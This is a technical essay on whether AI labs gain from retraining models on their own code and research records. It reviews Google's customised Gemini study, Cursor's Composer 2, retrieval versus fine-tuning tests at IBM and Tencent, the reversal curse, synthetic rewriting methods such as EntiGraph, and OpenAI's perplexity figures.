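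Some developers in the control group complained that the tool had become worse, and some looked for ways around the experiment to get the customised model back, which suggests that they could feel the difference. But it also means that the test took a familiar tool away from part of the control group. Those developers may have learned to phrase requests in a way that suited the customised model, and annoyed people may reject more suggestions. Both effects would make the measured gap too large. If the most dissatisfied developers did get around the experiment, however, the remaining control group was easier to please and the measured gap is too small. Seven working days are hardly enough for habits to settle, so the direction of these results is more reliable than their exact size.

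The baseline was Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro came out two months after the test, but Kini and colleagues used the older model in their paper because their internal benchmark data were most complete for it. They therefore don't show whether an ordinary Gemini 3 would have matched a customised Gemini 2.5. If it would have, the customisation improved the model about as much as one generation of general progress, and Google would have to repeat it with every release to stay ahead. A lab could do that, as discussed in the previous section, but each lead would last only some months.

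The study covered only records of human work, a limitation that matters more as such records become scarce. Kini and colleagues report that AI now writes or drafts over 75 per cent of Google's code, but they give no evidence on how well that code would work as training data.

### Benchmark scores

Kini and colleagues also ran both models on standard tests and divided the customised model's score by ordinary Gemini's. A ratio above 1 means the customised model did better.

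| Test | What it measures | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Aider Polyglot, edit blocks | Editing code by search and replace | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported problems in open-source projects | 1.05 |
| Google SWE Tasks | Typical tasks of a Google engineer | 1.05 |
| Google Code Transformations | Changing Google code on request | 1.04 |
| ARC AGI | Abstract puzzles | 1.04 |
| LiveCodeBench, unit tests | Wider coding ability | 0.97 |
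| MMMU-Pro | Reasoning about text and images | 0.96 |
| Aider Polyglot, unified diffs | Editing code in a strict line format | 0.94 |
| IMO AnswerBench | Olympiad mathematics | 0.94 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions from many fields | 0.84 |

The customised model gained no more on Google's own tasks than on SWE-bench Verified, which uses public code. If it had mainly learned facts about Google, it would probably have gained more on Google's tasks. Much of what it learned may have been a general skill at changing existing code, which it could develop from millions of before-and-after pairs and apply anywhere. Kini and colleagues explain the 1.13 ratio this way, pointing to the many review comments in the training data that refer to one particular block of code. The internal tests may also supply the relevant files in the prompt, which would make knowledge of Google matter less there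 than in real work. The ratios come without scores or margins of error, so a difference between 1.04 and 1.05 may mean nothing.

Skill at editing code is valuable, but a lab can train it on public repositories. Only the local facts justify using private data, and in Google's results, the evidence that the model learned those facts comes almost entirely from the developers rather than the benchmarks.

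The customised model scored about a sixth lower on Humanity's Last Exam. Kini and colleagues call the differences on such expert-level tests marginal, and they are for an engineer who wants a build repaired. But a research model has to read new papers and reason about unfamiliar methods, so a lab would want to know what the model got worse at before giving it to researchers.

### Migrations and faster code

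Google's advertising division stored user and campaign IDs as 32-bit integers. These can take about 4.3 billion different values, so the division had to move to 64 bits before the IDs overflowed. All code that stores, compares or passes on an ID had to change too, including ten-year-old tests. Google used the customised model for this and estimates that the work took half as long as it would have by hand. AI wrote 80 per cent of the submitted code changes without human edits.

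In a second migration, the model moved 5,359 test files from an old testing framework to its successor in three months. Engineers committed about 87 per cent of the AI-generated code unchanged, and the main bottleneck was finding people to review it. A third system searches Google's code for wasteful patterns and uses the model to write faster replacements. It has made over 6,400 changes to production code, which save an estimated 500,000 processor cores a quarter.

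No group of engineers did the same jobs with ordinary Gemini, so these figures measure how useful AI was at Google, but not how much the company's records contributed. The model was also changing. Google published a separate account of its migrations in January 2025, so an earlier version than the one in the September test must have done at least some of that work.

A lab has many similar jobs, such as moving its training code to a new kind of chip or updating several hundred old experiment configurations. Searching for wasteful code is even closer to AI research, because computing power limits how many experiments a lab can run. In all these cases, someone has already decided what a good result is, and a test or measurement can confirm it within hours or days. In the Google study, the model never had to judge whether a project was worth doing.

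### Cursor's private code as a test

Cursor makes a code editor built around AI agents, and it too has a private codebase. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model the company built from Kimi K2.5, a general model with public weights and about a trillion parameters. Cursor first continued the model's pretraining on a large dataset of mostly code, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks.

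Cursor used its own code to compare possible starting models, because no model had seen it. The report doesn't list this code among the training data. The team joined all its files in alphabetical order and added up −log P over the whole text. Unlike an average per token, this total allows a fair comparison between models that split text into tokens of different lengths. DeepSeek V3.2 had the lowest total, and so did best, with 11.75 million compared with 13.81 million for Kimi K2.5 and 14.11 million for GLM-5.

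Cursor still chose Kimi, partly because it ran efficiently on the company's systems. Kimi had also done best of the three on FreshBench, a test of coding knowledge, scoring 83 per cent to DeepSeek's 69. Cursor based the test's questions on what an earlier Composer model found when it had to stop and read a library's source code or search the web. A model that can answer them from memory can skip that step. A research lab could build the same kind of test from its own agents' sessions, which would measure fairly directly whether retraining had saved them any reading.

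During continued pretraining, the model's error on Cursor's code fell by roughly the same amount with each doubling of the training. So a model can get much better at predicting a company's private code by training on other people's code. If a lab retrained a model on its own records and the model's log-perplexity dropped, the lab would have to work out how much of the drop any large amount of good code would have produced.

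Cursor also checked whether lower error leads to better agents. It gave three copies of a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, different amounts of continued pretraining, then a little supervised fine-tuning and identical reinforcement learning. The versions with lower error earned higher rewards. This supports log-perplexity as an early sign of progress, though the evidence comes from three versions of one model and from tasks whose results Cursor could score.

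The finished Composer 2 scored 61.3 per cent on CursorBench, a set of tasks from Cursor's own engineers' sessions. Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had none of Cursor's training, scored 63.9 per cent. In one task, a program reports failure after three attempts although the second and third succeeded. The agent gets a terse complaint, a pointer to the code and many logs full of unrelated warnings. It has to discover that a build tool mistranslates one feature of the programming language, which causes an error from an earlier attempt to carry over into later ones. This is much like the data-loader fault, and Composer 2 tackles such tasks by investigating the code it is given.

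Cursor trained Composer 2 in a close copy of its own working environment, with the same tools. It doesn't separate the effect of this training from that of continued pretraining in the final model. The results at least show that a company can greatly improve a model's performance on its own engineers' problems without training it on the company's files.

### Other company models

A third case is of limited relevance. In *Software Engineering LLMs*, Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues (2026) describe a 92-billion-parameter coding model that a large, unnamed technology company trained from scratch and that serves more than 100,000 of its developers. The researchers can't disclose the full training mixture, so it is unclear how much of the company's own code went into it. The experiment they report used 306 public Python projects.

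Ebrahimi and colleagues wanted to improve the model's refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. They used established programming tools to make thousands of small changes in the public projects, such as renaming a function everywhere it occurs. Another AI model then attempted the same changes from a short instruction. The researchers kept an attempt only if it made the requested change and every test that had passed before still passed. This left 4,572 worked examples totalling 72.5 million tokens, less than half a per cent of the code-related data in the model's previous round of training.

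The small addition raised the model's success rate from 43 to 61 per cent on one refactoring benchmark, and from 62 to 67 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing reported problems. At building whole programs from scratch, the model got better with two of the four agent tools tested and worse with the other two.

Less than a ten-thousandth of Google's trillion tokens made a clear difference, but they were thousands of checked demonstrations of much the same skill, and 96 per cent of the tasks were renamings. A lab's record of a new training method might give a model much less to learn from, such as one report and a few arguments in a chat channel.

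The model never learned to split an overgrown class (a bundle of related data and functions) into two sensible ones. Ebrahimi and colleagues had no training examples for this, because deciding which parts belong together takes design judgement, which they couldn't check automatically. The same limit would probably apply to a lab's research decisions.

Companies outside software use their specialised models quite narrowly. The information company Thomson Reuters continued pretraining an open model on a 200-billion-token mixture, including its legal and regulatory texts. Lorica (2026), in *What I learned from companies training their own models*, reports that this model handles 5 to 10 per cent of the work inside the company's legal assistant, mainly reading large piles of contracts. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still do much of the rest. The final training run cost less than $450,000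 in computing power, but the company's technology chief puts the whole two-year effort at about $40 million. A lab's extra cost would be smaller because it already employs the people and owns the machines, but preparing internal records would take staff away from work on the next model.

### What the AI labs have disclosed

No known public statement from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind describes training a model on the company's own research records. The closest example is Google's work on models trained on its own code. Capital Brief's *Google launches strike team to improve AI coding models*, citing The Information, describes a Google DeepMind team set up to catch up with Anthropic in coding. Google was putting more emphasis on models for its own staff, which requires training on its code. Heise's *Google forms "Strike Team" to improve its coding AI models* says Google can't release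 such models because they contain trade secrets, but can use them to help build better public ones. According to The Decoder's *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic*, Google co-founder Sergey Brin told employees that stronger coding was a step towards AI that can improve itself. None of these reports mentions experiment results or research discussions.

The labs' official disclosures don't make clear whether they train models on their own code and research records. European law requires companies to publish a summary of the data used to train their general-purpose models. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers Gemini 3 Pro, includes datasets that the company generates in its business operations or gets "directly from its workforce". This could mean research notes, source code, or example answers that employees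 wrote for training. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the company and its vendors create data to improve the model, partly with the help of experienced professionals, and doesn't mention internal code or research. In an account of its own use of AI, OpenAI does describe an internal agent that turns every interaction into training data, but the agent handles customer support, which is very different from running experiments.

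Some evidence suggests that OpenAI keeps its own code out of at least the first stage of training. *Understanding perplexity in language model evaluation*, an anonymous page of study notes, says OpenAI considers its internal codebase the best test of a model. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) confirms that the company uses its code as a test, reporting how well successive base models predict it as an example of unseen text. If the code was unseen, those base models had not trained on it. OpenAI could still train on other internal records, or add the code at a later stage, but it could no longer use any file it trained on as a clean test.

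Anthropic has filed summaries for several Claude models. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a project that grades such filings, gives most of them a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Anthropic's privacy policy, as reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy*, lists public web pages, commercial datasets, users and crowd workers as sources of training data. But the list concerns personal data, so the absence of research records is weak evidence that Anthropic doesn't train on them. California also has a disclosure law, and PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found that the first filings by OpenAI and Anthropic were broad and gave little detail about particular datasets.

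The lack of any mention in these documents is therefore weak evidence that the labs don't train models on their own code and records. The European summaries cover models that companies put on the market, and a lab that trained a model on its secrets would most likely keep that model for its own staff. Gemini for Google, for example, appears neither in AIAL's list of published summaries nor among the models for which AIAL considers a summary missing.

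## Whether training turns documents into knowledge a model can use

Plain next-token training on a lab's records rewards a model for continuing those documents correctly, which doesn't guarantee that the model can use what they contain. For example, a model can learn to finish the sentence "run 412 diverged because the warm-up was" and still be unable to say which past run had a warm-up problem, or to spot the same mistake in a new launch script.

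Researchers have studied this gap closely since 2023, often by teaching models invented facts, which the models can't have known already. Training on the original documents worked poorly in most of these experiments. Training worked much better when a model first rewrote the documents in many different ways.

### Facts that appear once

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, added passages of invented facts to the pretraining data of OLMo, an open model. Each time OLMo trained on a passage, it assigned a higher probability to the facts in it, then lost part of that gain as it trained on other text. The gains accumulated if a fact reappeared soon enough, but faded between appearances if it was rare. Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, likewise describe recall from the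 weights as unreliable and largely dependent on how common a fact is in the training data.

This favours a lab's biggest problems, which tend to appear in several places, such as a launch script, a chat argument, a code review and a report, whereas a failed experiment may appear in only a single line.

Training a model on the same file a hundred times is a poor substitute for training it on differently worded versions. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1*, wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people, with facts such as their birthplace, university and employer. They trained small models on the biographies until the models could reproduce them, then trained the models to answer questions about half the people and tested them on the other half. Models trained on only one version of each biography answered about 10 per cent of the questions correctly, compared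 with about 97 per cent for models trained on five versions that differed in wording and sentence order.

Allen-Zhu and Li's explanation is that if the sentence about a woman's employer always follows the same sentence about her university, the model can predict the employer from the words just before it without connecting it to her name. They trained their models from scratch, and a large model already trained on much of the internet may need less variety. But a lab that only trained on the same files more times would be repeating the condition that did badly in their experiments.

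### Facts that work in one direction

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on sentences about invented celebrities. Some sentences put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Others, about different people, put the description first. When tested in the order it had learned, GPT-3 got 50 per cent of answers right for the name-first facts and 97 per cent for the description-first ones. In the opposite order, it got almost none right. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes this result as the right answer being no more likely than random words.

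The same thing happens with real people. GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, 79 per cent of the time, but correctly named the celebrity child only 33 per cent of the time when given the parent's name.

Later work showed that the weakness depends on how a model is trained and can be reduced. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama, which predicts each token from the ones before it, with GLM, which learns by filling in blanks. GLM scored about 80 per cent on a reversal test where Llama scored zero, and a modified form of fine-tuning raised Llama's score by about 70 points. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact in the reversed version. With the same amount of computation, these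 models did far better than ordinary models on reversed questions.

More text doesn't solve the problem, and Golovneva and colleagues attribute this to Zipf's law. A few facts appear constantly and very many appear rarely, so many facts occur in only one order even in trillions of tokens. Nearly everything in a lab's records is rare in this sense.

Experiment notes also tend to present facts in the opposite order from the one an agent needs. The note on run 412 starts with the run and then gives the cause, but an agent looking at a failing run starts with a symptom and has to find the cause, and perhaps an earlier run with the same trouble. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* found that models that failed to produce a reversed fact could often pick it out of a multiple-choice list. An agent that first writes down ten possible causes might therefore recognise the right one, if it is on the list.

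### Facts in separate documents

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2025), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned models including GPT-4o on pairs of invented facts, such as whom a person married and where the spouse was born. They then asked the models where the first person's spouse was born. When the two facts came from separate documents, the models did no better than chance if they had to answer at once, but they could answer if they wrote out the intermediate step. They could also combine an invented fact with one learned well in pretraining.

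This problem is less serious than it was for earlier models because agents now reason in writing before they act, but an agent still has to recall the first fact. Suppose one document records the failure of run 412 and another mentions that a new project copied its settings. An agent can connect the two only if its written reasoning covers where the settings came from.

### Rewriting a small corpus

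The main remedy is to have a model write the variety that the documents lack. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) introduced a method for this, EntiGraph, and tried it on QuALITY, a collection of articles and stories with reading-comprehension questions. The texts come to 1.3 million tokens, which is tiny by the standards of pretraining. The procedure has four steps:

1. GPT-4 Turbo reads a document and lists the entities in it, meaning the people, places, objects and ideas.
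2. It receives the document again with two or three of those entities, and writes about how they are connected in that document.
3. It repeats this for many combinations, until the 1.3 million tokens have become 455 million.
4. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, continues its pretraining on the new text and then answers questions about the documents without seeing them.

A document with n entities has n(n−1)/2 pairs, so writing one text per pair gives 190 texts for twenty entities, not counting any texts about groups of three. Each text restates some of the same facts in a different way. A name that always came first in the original will come second in some of the new texts, and facts that were pages apart will often appear in the same paragraph. This helps a model recall facts in either direction and combine them.

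Before this training, Llama answered about 39 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Training on the original documents lowered its score slightly, while training on the EntiGraph text raised it to 56 per cent. Each doubling of the generated text added roughly the same amount. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which returns to the experiment, puts the gain from the EntiGraph text at 80 per cent of the gain from having the documents available when the model answers. Repeatedly rephrasing the documents soon stopped helping, so the links between entities seem to matter more than new wording.

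GPT-4 Turbo is much stronger than Llama 3 8B, but a leading lab has no stronger model to write training text for its own. Later methods depend less on a stronger model. In Lin and colleagues' Active Reading, the model itself proposes ways to study a document and then carries them out. *EVE* (2026), a project to build a language model for Earth observation, uses Active Reading and publishes its prompts. The generating model gets one strategy and one passage, with an instruction to return only the resulting document. For an experiment report, a strategy might be to put the events in order or to explain the result to a new colleague.

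*EVE* also rewrites questions so that they make sense without the source, which a lab would need to do too. "Why did the run diverge?" is clear to someone reading the note, but in training it could refer to any of thousands of runs, so it has to become "Why did run 412 diverge?"

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to make a model better at writing its own training text. The model read a passage, wrote out implications of it, trained on them, and then answered questions without the passage. It earned a reward when its answers improved. After training on its own text, the model answered about 40 per cent of questions correctly before the reinforcement learning and 47 per cent after it, slightly more than with text from GPT-4.1.

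| Test, answered without the documents | After training on the plain text | After training on generated text |
|---|---|---|
| Articles and stories (*Synthetic continued pretraining*) | 38% | 56% |
| Wikipedia facts (Lin and colleagues) | about 16% | 66% |
| Company financial filings (Lin and colleagues) | about 10% | 26% |
| Short passages (Zweiger and colleagues) | 33.5% | 47% |

The tests differ too much to compare the rows with each other. The financial filings are probably the closest to a lab's experiment records, since both consist largely of numbers about particular cases. Even after Active Reading, the model got about three in four questions about the filings wrong. The model had only eight billion parameters, and a current large one would presumably do better, but such numbers are clearly harder to learn than encyclopedia facts.

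The method does work on a large scale. Lin and colleagues also trained a model of the same size on a trillion generated tokens about Wikipedia, as many as in Google's mixture of internal records. It beat models with hundreds of billions of parameters on factual questions.

Self-distillation instead trains a copy of the model that doesn't have the document to answer like a copy that has it in context, bringing P(answer | question) close to P(answer | document, question). In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues used a version of this to teach a model about events later than its training data, and the model learned them better than with ordinary fine-tuning. The second copy can learn only what the first gets from the document, so if the first misreads an experiment report, the process will train the misreading into the second copy.

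Nearly all these tests ask the model a direct question. An agent reviewing a launch script, however, has to bring up a relevant failure, such as one involving warm-up, without being asked. High scores on direct questions are only indirect evidence that it would do so.

### From one experiment note to a usable lesson

The note on run 412 reads, in full, "run 412 diverged because the warm-up was too short". Warm-up is the opening part of a training run, when the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) climbs from near zero to its full value. If the learning rate climbs too fast, the run can diverge, meaning that the model's error shoots up and never recovers.

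A good general model has already learned from public writing that a short warm-up can do this. It can't have learned how short was too short on this lab's systems, and the note doesn't give that either. So the first step is to collect facts from other records before generating anything. In this invented case, the configuration file shows that the learning rate reached its peak after 500 steps, and the log shows the error jumping at step 620. Run 415 had the same settings except for a warm-up of 2,000 steps, and it trained normally.

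Run 415 is the most important of these records. Without it, the note's causal explanation is one researcher's guess, and the generating model would confidently repeat that guess in several hundred versions. If nobody ran the comparison or recorded the result, rewriting the note cannot supply that result.

With the facts in hand, the generating model would have to produce at least the following:

| Kind of text | Example | Likely failure without it |
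|---|---|---|
| Restatements | Run 412 reached its full learning rate in 500 steps, and its error jumped at step 620. | The model can recite the note but not answer questions about it. |
| Reversed questions | Which run failed because of a short warm-up? | The model can get from the run to the cause, but not back. |
| Questions from the symptom | The error jumps soon after the learning rate peaks. What should the team check? | The lesson doesn't come up when a run is failing. |
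| Comparisons | Runs 412 and 415 differed only in warm-up, and only 412 diverged. | The model knows the claim but not the evidence for it. |
| New cases | A launch script for another model has 400 warm-up steps, and the review questions that setting. | The model can discuss run 412 but doesn't apply it elsewhere. |
| Counterexamples | A run with 2,000 warm-up steps diverged because of a corrupted data file. | The model blames warm-up for every divergence. |

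The new cases are the hardest to write well. They resemble Google's code review exercises, which also pair a problem with an edit, but in Google's exercises an engineer had made the edit and a colleague had approved it. Here the generating model has to work out whether 400 steps is too few for a different model. The single failure in run 412 doesn't settle that, because a larger model might need more steps and a smaller one might be fine with 400. A sensible training example would therefore recommend a short trial run.

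The volume of text is manageable. EntiGraph made its corpus 350 times larger. At that rate, a 500-token record, including the settings and the log, would become 175,000 tokens, and ten thousand such records would become 1.75 billion, less than 0.2% of Google's trillion. But no staff could read more than a small sample to check the text.

To test whether the model had learned the lesson, the lab could give it launch scripts from projects outside the training data and ask for an ordinary review, without mentioning divergence. Some scripts would have a warm-up that is too short and others would be fine. The lab would run the same test on the model as it was before training, since that version might already catch the worst cases. If the trained model objects to the warm-up in every script, it hasn't learned to recognize which ones are too short, and its users will soon ignore it.

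### How predictable OpenAI's code already is

Rewriting is worth the trouble only for things the model can't already infer. OpenAI has published some evidence on how much that is for code. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the log-perplexity of the company's base models (those that have finished pretraining but not post-training) on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of their training. The figure was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and it has recently fallen below 0.8.

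*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that these averages use the natural logarithm. Raising e to the negative of a score therefore gives a typical probability (strictly, a geometric mean). This is about 0.37 for GPT-3.5, which scores 0.99, and 0.40 for GPT-4, which scores 0.91. A score of 0.8 corresponds to 0.45, and a score of 0.69 would correspond to one half. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at scores between about 0.68 and 0.70.

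So a general model can already predict much of a lab's code without having seen the files. Much of any program consists of brackets, common commands and names that appeared a few lines earlier, which a model can predict without knowing anything about the company. But the average score gives little idea of how many local facts the model still lacks. In a file of 1,000 tokens with a log-perplexity of 0.80 per token, the total is 800. Suppose five of the tokens depend on local facts, such as the name of an internal tool, and the model gives each correct value a probability of one in a thousand. Each of those tokens adds 6.9 to the total, and together they add about 35. If retraining taught the model all five perfectly, the score would fall only to about 0.765, even though those five tokens might determine whether the program runs.

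The recent improvement has been fast. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The multiple depends on how one draws the lines, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten.

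gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a fairly ordinary explanation for the break, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the accumulated research, along with much more computing power, within a few months. The individual scores fit this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little, despite being almost three years apart, and that the improvement starts with GPT-5.3. If gw is right, OpenAI's models got better at predicting its code mostly because they got better at predicting text in general.

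OpenAI's disclosures don't rule out the other possibility, that the company began training on more of its own code. Weights & Biases, which sells software for tracking training runs, reports that OpenAI kept its test code out of GPT-4.5's training data. But training on other internal files could still have helped, because a company's files resemble each other and call the same functions. If OpenAI trained on such files, that might have caused part of the decline in 2026. OpenAI could check this by scoring the same models on new public code. Much faster improvement on its private code than on the public code would suggest that the models had learned something specific to the company.

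The measurements also have weaknesses. OpenAI acknowledges that the set of held-out code is small. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If one tokenizer splits a file into 1,000 tokens and another into 1,250, a total error of 800 works out to 0.80 per token with the first and 0.64 with the second. For the same reason, Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, warns against directly comparing OpenAI's scores with those of Anthropic, whose models use many more tokens per word. Cursor avoided the problem by comparing total error over its whole codebase.

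A lower score also doesn't mean an equally large improvement in useful work. According to Techkoll, METR found no matching break in 2026 in two broad indices of what models can do. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss, another name for this measure, doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much improvement the measure misses. Among open reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index still rose about half as fast as for the best open models overall.

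The score could also understate what a lab gains from retraining if the model learned a few local facts, such as the settings of run 412, that matter a great deal in practice but barely change the average. As general models improve, such facts should make up a growing share of the remaining error, because they don't appear in public text.

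## Retraining compared with retrieval, notes and long context

An agent could also look up run 412 when it needs to, without any new training. To find out which works better, researchers would have to train one copy of a model on a company's records, let another copy search the same records, and give both the same work. Google's study of its own model does not include this comparison. Teams at IBM and Tencent each ran it on private code and reached opposite conclusions. Both teams tested small models on code completion, which is much simpler than finding out why a training run failed.

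### Code completion at IBM and Tencent

In *Automated Customization of LLMs for Enterprise Code Repositories Using Semantic Scopes*, Finkler, Janssen and colleagues at IBM Research (2026) used two private repositories: a database program with 13 million lines of C and C++, and a Java platform for managing a company's assets and buildings. They divided the code into semantic scopes, stretches of code that each form one meaningful unit, such as the arguments of a function call, the body of a loop or a whole function. In these languages the units usually sit between matching brackets, so a program can find them without human help. The team kept scopes of 50 to 1,000 bytes and paired each with the code just before it, which gave 200,000 pairs for the database program.

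Fine-tuning and retrieval used the same pairs, each consisting of a piece of code and the scope that follows it. In fine-tuning, the model learned to write the scope and then stop. In retrieval, the unmodified model received a few scopes whose preceding code most resembled the code at the programmer's cursor. The models were Llama 3.1 and IBM's Granite, each with eight billion parameters.

Finkler and colleagues scored the output by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character edits needed to turn it into the right answer, so lower is better. The table gives Granite's results on the database program. Each score counts only whichever opening part of the output came closest to the right answer.

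| Code to complete | Unmodified | With retrieval | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments of a function call | 84 | 82 | 42 |
| Logging call | 347 | 170 | 129 |
| Function body | 404 | 338 | 321 |
| Body of a "for" loop | 284 | 301 | 238 |
| "If" branch | 188 | 194 | 229 |
| "Else" branch | 186 | 171 | 189 |

Fine-tuning helped most with function calls and logging, where the company has fixed conventions. These conventions resemble Google's build rules, which a model can't deduce. Fine-tuning did not help with "if" and "else" branches, which vary more from one programmer to the next.

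On the full output, fine-tuning beat retrieval by a large margin in every comparison. Granite's distances on the database program ranged from 45 to 1,266 after fine-tuning and never fell below 9,000 with retrieval. Most of that gap comes from the retrieval version writing long after it should have stopped. The extra text annoys programmers, and the developers' opinions followed the full distance most closely. But the gap is a poor measure of what the model knows, and a simple rule that cuts the output at the closing bracket would probably remove much of it.

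Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning with retrieval in *RAG or Fine-tuning?*, using 120,000 C++ files from the Tencent department that runs WeChat, China's largest messaging service. They tested six models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters. Each model saw twenty lines of code and had to write the next one. On average, the models got 25 per cent of lines exactly right without either method, 44 per cent after fine-tuning, and 54 per cent with the best form of retrieval.

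That form was BM25, an old method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. With two neural search methods instead, retrieval did slightly worse than fine-tuning, and with a third, CodeBERT, it did no better than picking snippets at random. Finkler and colleagues searched with a small general-purpose model for comparing sentences and report no test of keyword search, so fine-tuning may have beaten a rather weak version of retrieval.

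The tests also differed in how often the right answer was available to copy. Finkler and colleagues checked that the desired code did not appear in the training data. Wang and colleagues removed duplicate files but don't describe checking whether individual target lines appeared in the training data, and company code is often repetitive. Retrieval probably does well when somebody has already written almost the same line, while training helps more when the model has to apply a local convention to new names. A lab's agents would face both situations, since they would update old launch scripts, which is mostly copying, and also diagnose new failures, which isn't.

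When Wang and colleagues increased the code collection from 90,000 to 120,000 files, fine-tuning improved by only 0.35 percentage points, while keyword retrieval improved by 2.26. They measured this on their three smallest Qwen models, and a large model could presumably learn more from the added files. The result still favours search for a lab whose records grow every day.

### One search or many

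Retrieval in both studies meant a single automatic search before the model wrote anything, whereas an agent can read what it finds, notice what is missing and search again. C3 AI's coding test covered both approaches. The company's software depends on a proprietary "Type System" that public training data doesn't cover. Lorica reports that models with retrieval alone passed 11 per cent of the test. The best general models passed around 60 per cent when run as agents with tools, but took about two minutes per response.

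Lorica gives no score for Narwhal, the customised model that C3 AI is promoting, so the figures don't show how much training added. The rise from 11 to 60 per cent is still informative because it came without any change to the weights. Anyone who wants to show that a lab needs retraining should compare retraining with an agent that can search repeatedly. A two-minute wait is long for a programmer at a keyboard, but short for an agent that would otherwise spend five hours tracing a data-loader fault.

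*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compares eight ways of updating one small model, Qwen3-8B, including rewritten instructions, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. One test used facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. GEPA, a method that repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions, did best on the changed facts, scoring 0.24 out of 1 in the last round, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. A form of self-distillation did worse on both changed and unchanged facts, and its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. Reinforcement learning was the best of the methods that change the weights, with an average gain of 1.6 points on the changed facts and no similar loss on unchanged ones. All these scores are low, and none of the eight methods let the model search the current articles, as most people would to check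 a fact that had recently changed.

Another test in the same paper suits training better. The model read companies' annual reports and predicted whether each share price would rise over the next 30 days. No single report contains the answer, and any useful pattern is faint and spread over many reports. With self-distillation, accuracy on later years rose to about 62 per cent. The two methods based on written instructions got worse on later years, and GEPA mostly produced generic advice about financial analysis. The 62 per cent deserves some caution, because a model that always predicted a rise would also do well in a good year for shares. Labs have similar knowledge, such as a sense of which error curves will recover. If nobody has managed to write it down, an agent can't look it up, but training on thousands of curves and their outcomes might convey some of it.

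### Agents that carry notes from task to task

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures how much agents gain from their own earlier work. It gives them sequences of related tasks in six fields, including software engineering, disease forecasting and poker. In one sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about a database whose tables and columns have cryptic names. An agent that remembers what the names mean needs fewer queries for later questions. Halfway through, the database changes and some of that knowledge becomes wrong.

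Each system does every sequence twice, once keeping its experience and once starting fresh for each task. The benchmark's normalised gain is

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If an agent scores 0.40 when it starts fresh and 0.55 with experience, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 0.15 / 0.60, or 25 per cent. The best system in the paper, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its entire history in the context, gained 25.4 per cent. The same model with a notepad that it maintained itself gained 18.2 per cent. ACE, which keeps a written "playbook" of lessons, gained 8.6 per cent with GPT-5.4 and cost $63 a run. GPT-5.4 with its full history gained 20.1 per cent and cost $18 a run.

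So writing notes lost some of what the agents had experienced, much as Patel's summaries lost the reason for an optimisation. However, the sequences are only tens of tasks long, so the full history mostly fits in the context, whereas a year of work at a lab would not. Agents also held on to early conclusions. In the database sequence, some struggled to revise their ideas about the tables even after they received a message about the change.

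Newer models have since overtaken the ones behind these results. In Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #3* (2026), Asawa describes a later test by Anthropic in which its newer model Fable, managing its own notes, beat Opus and Sonnet on the benchmark. Asawa expects notes to become more reliable during 2026, but bets that learning in the weights has more potential because it changes how a model explores a problem as well as what it can recall. The paper tests no method that changes the weights, so the benchmark can't yet show whether Asawa is right.

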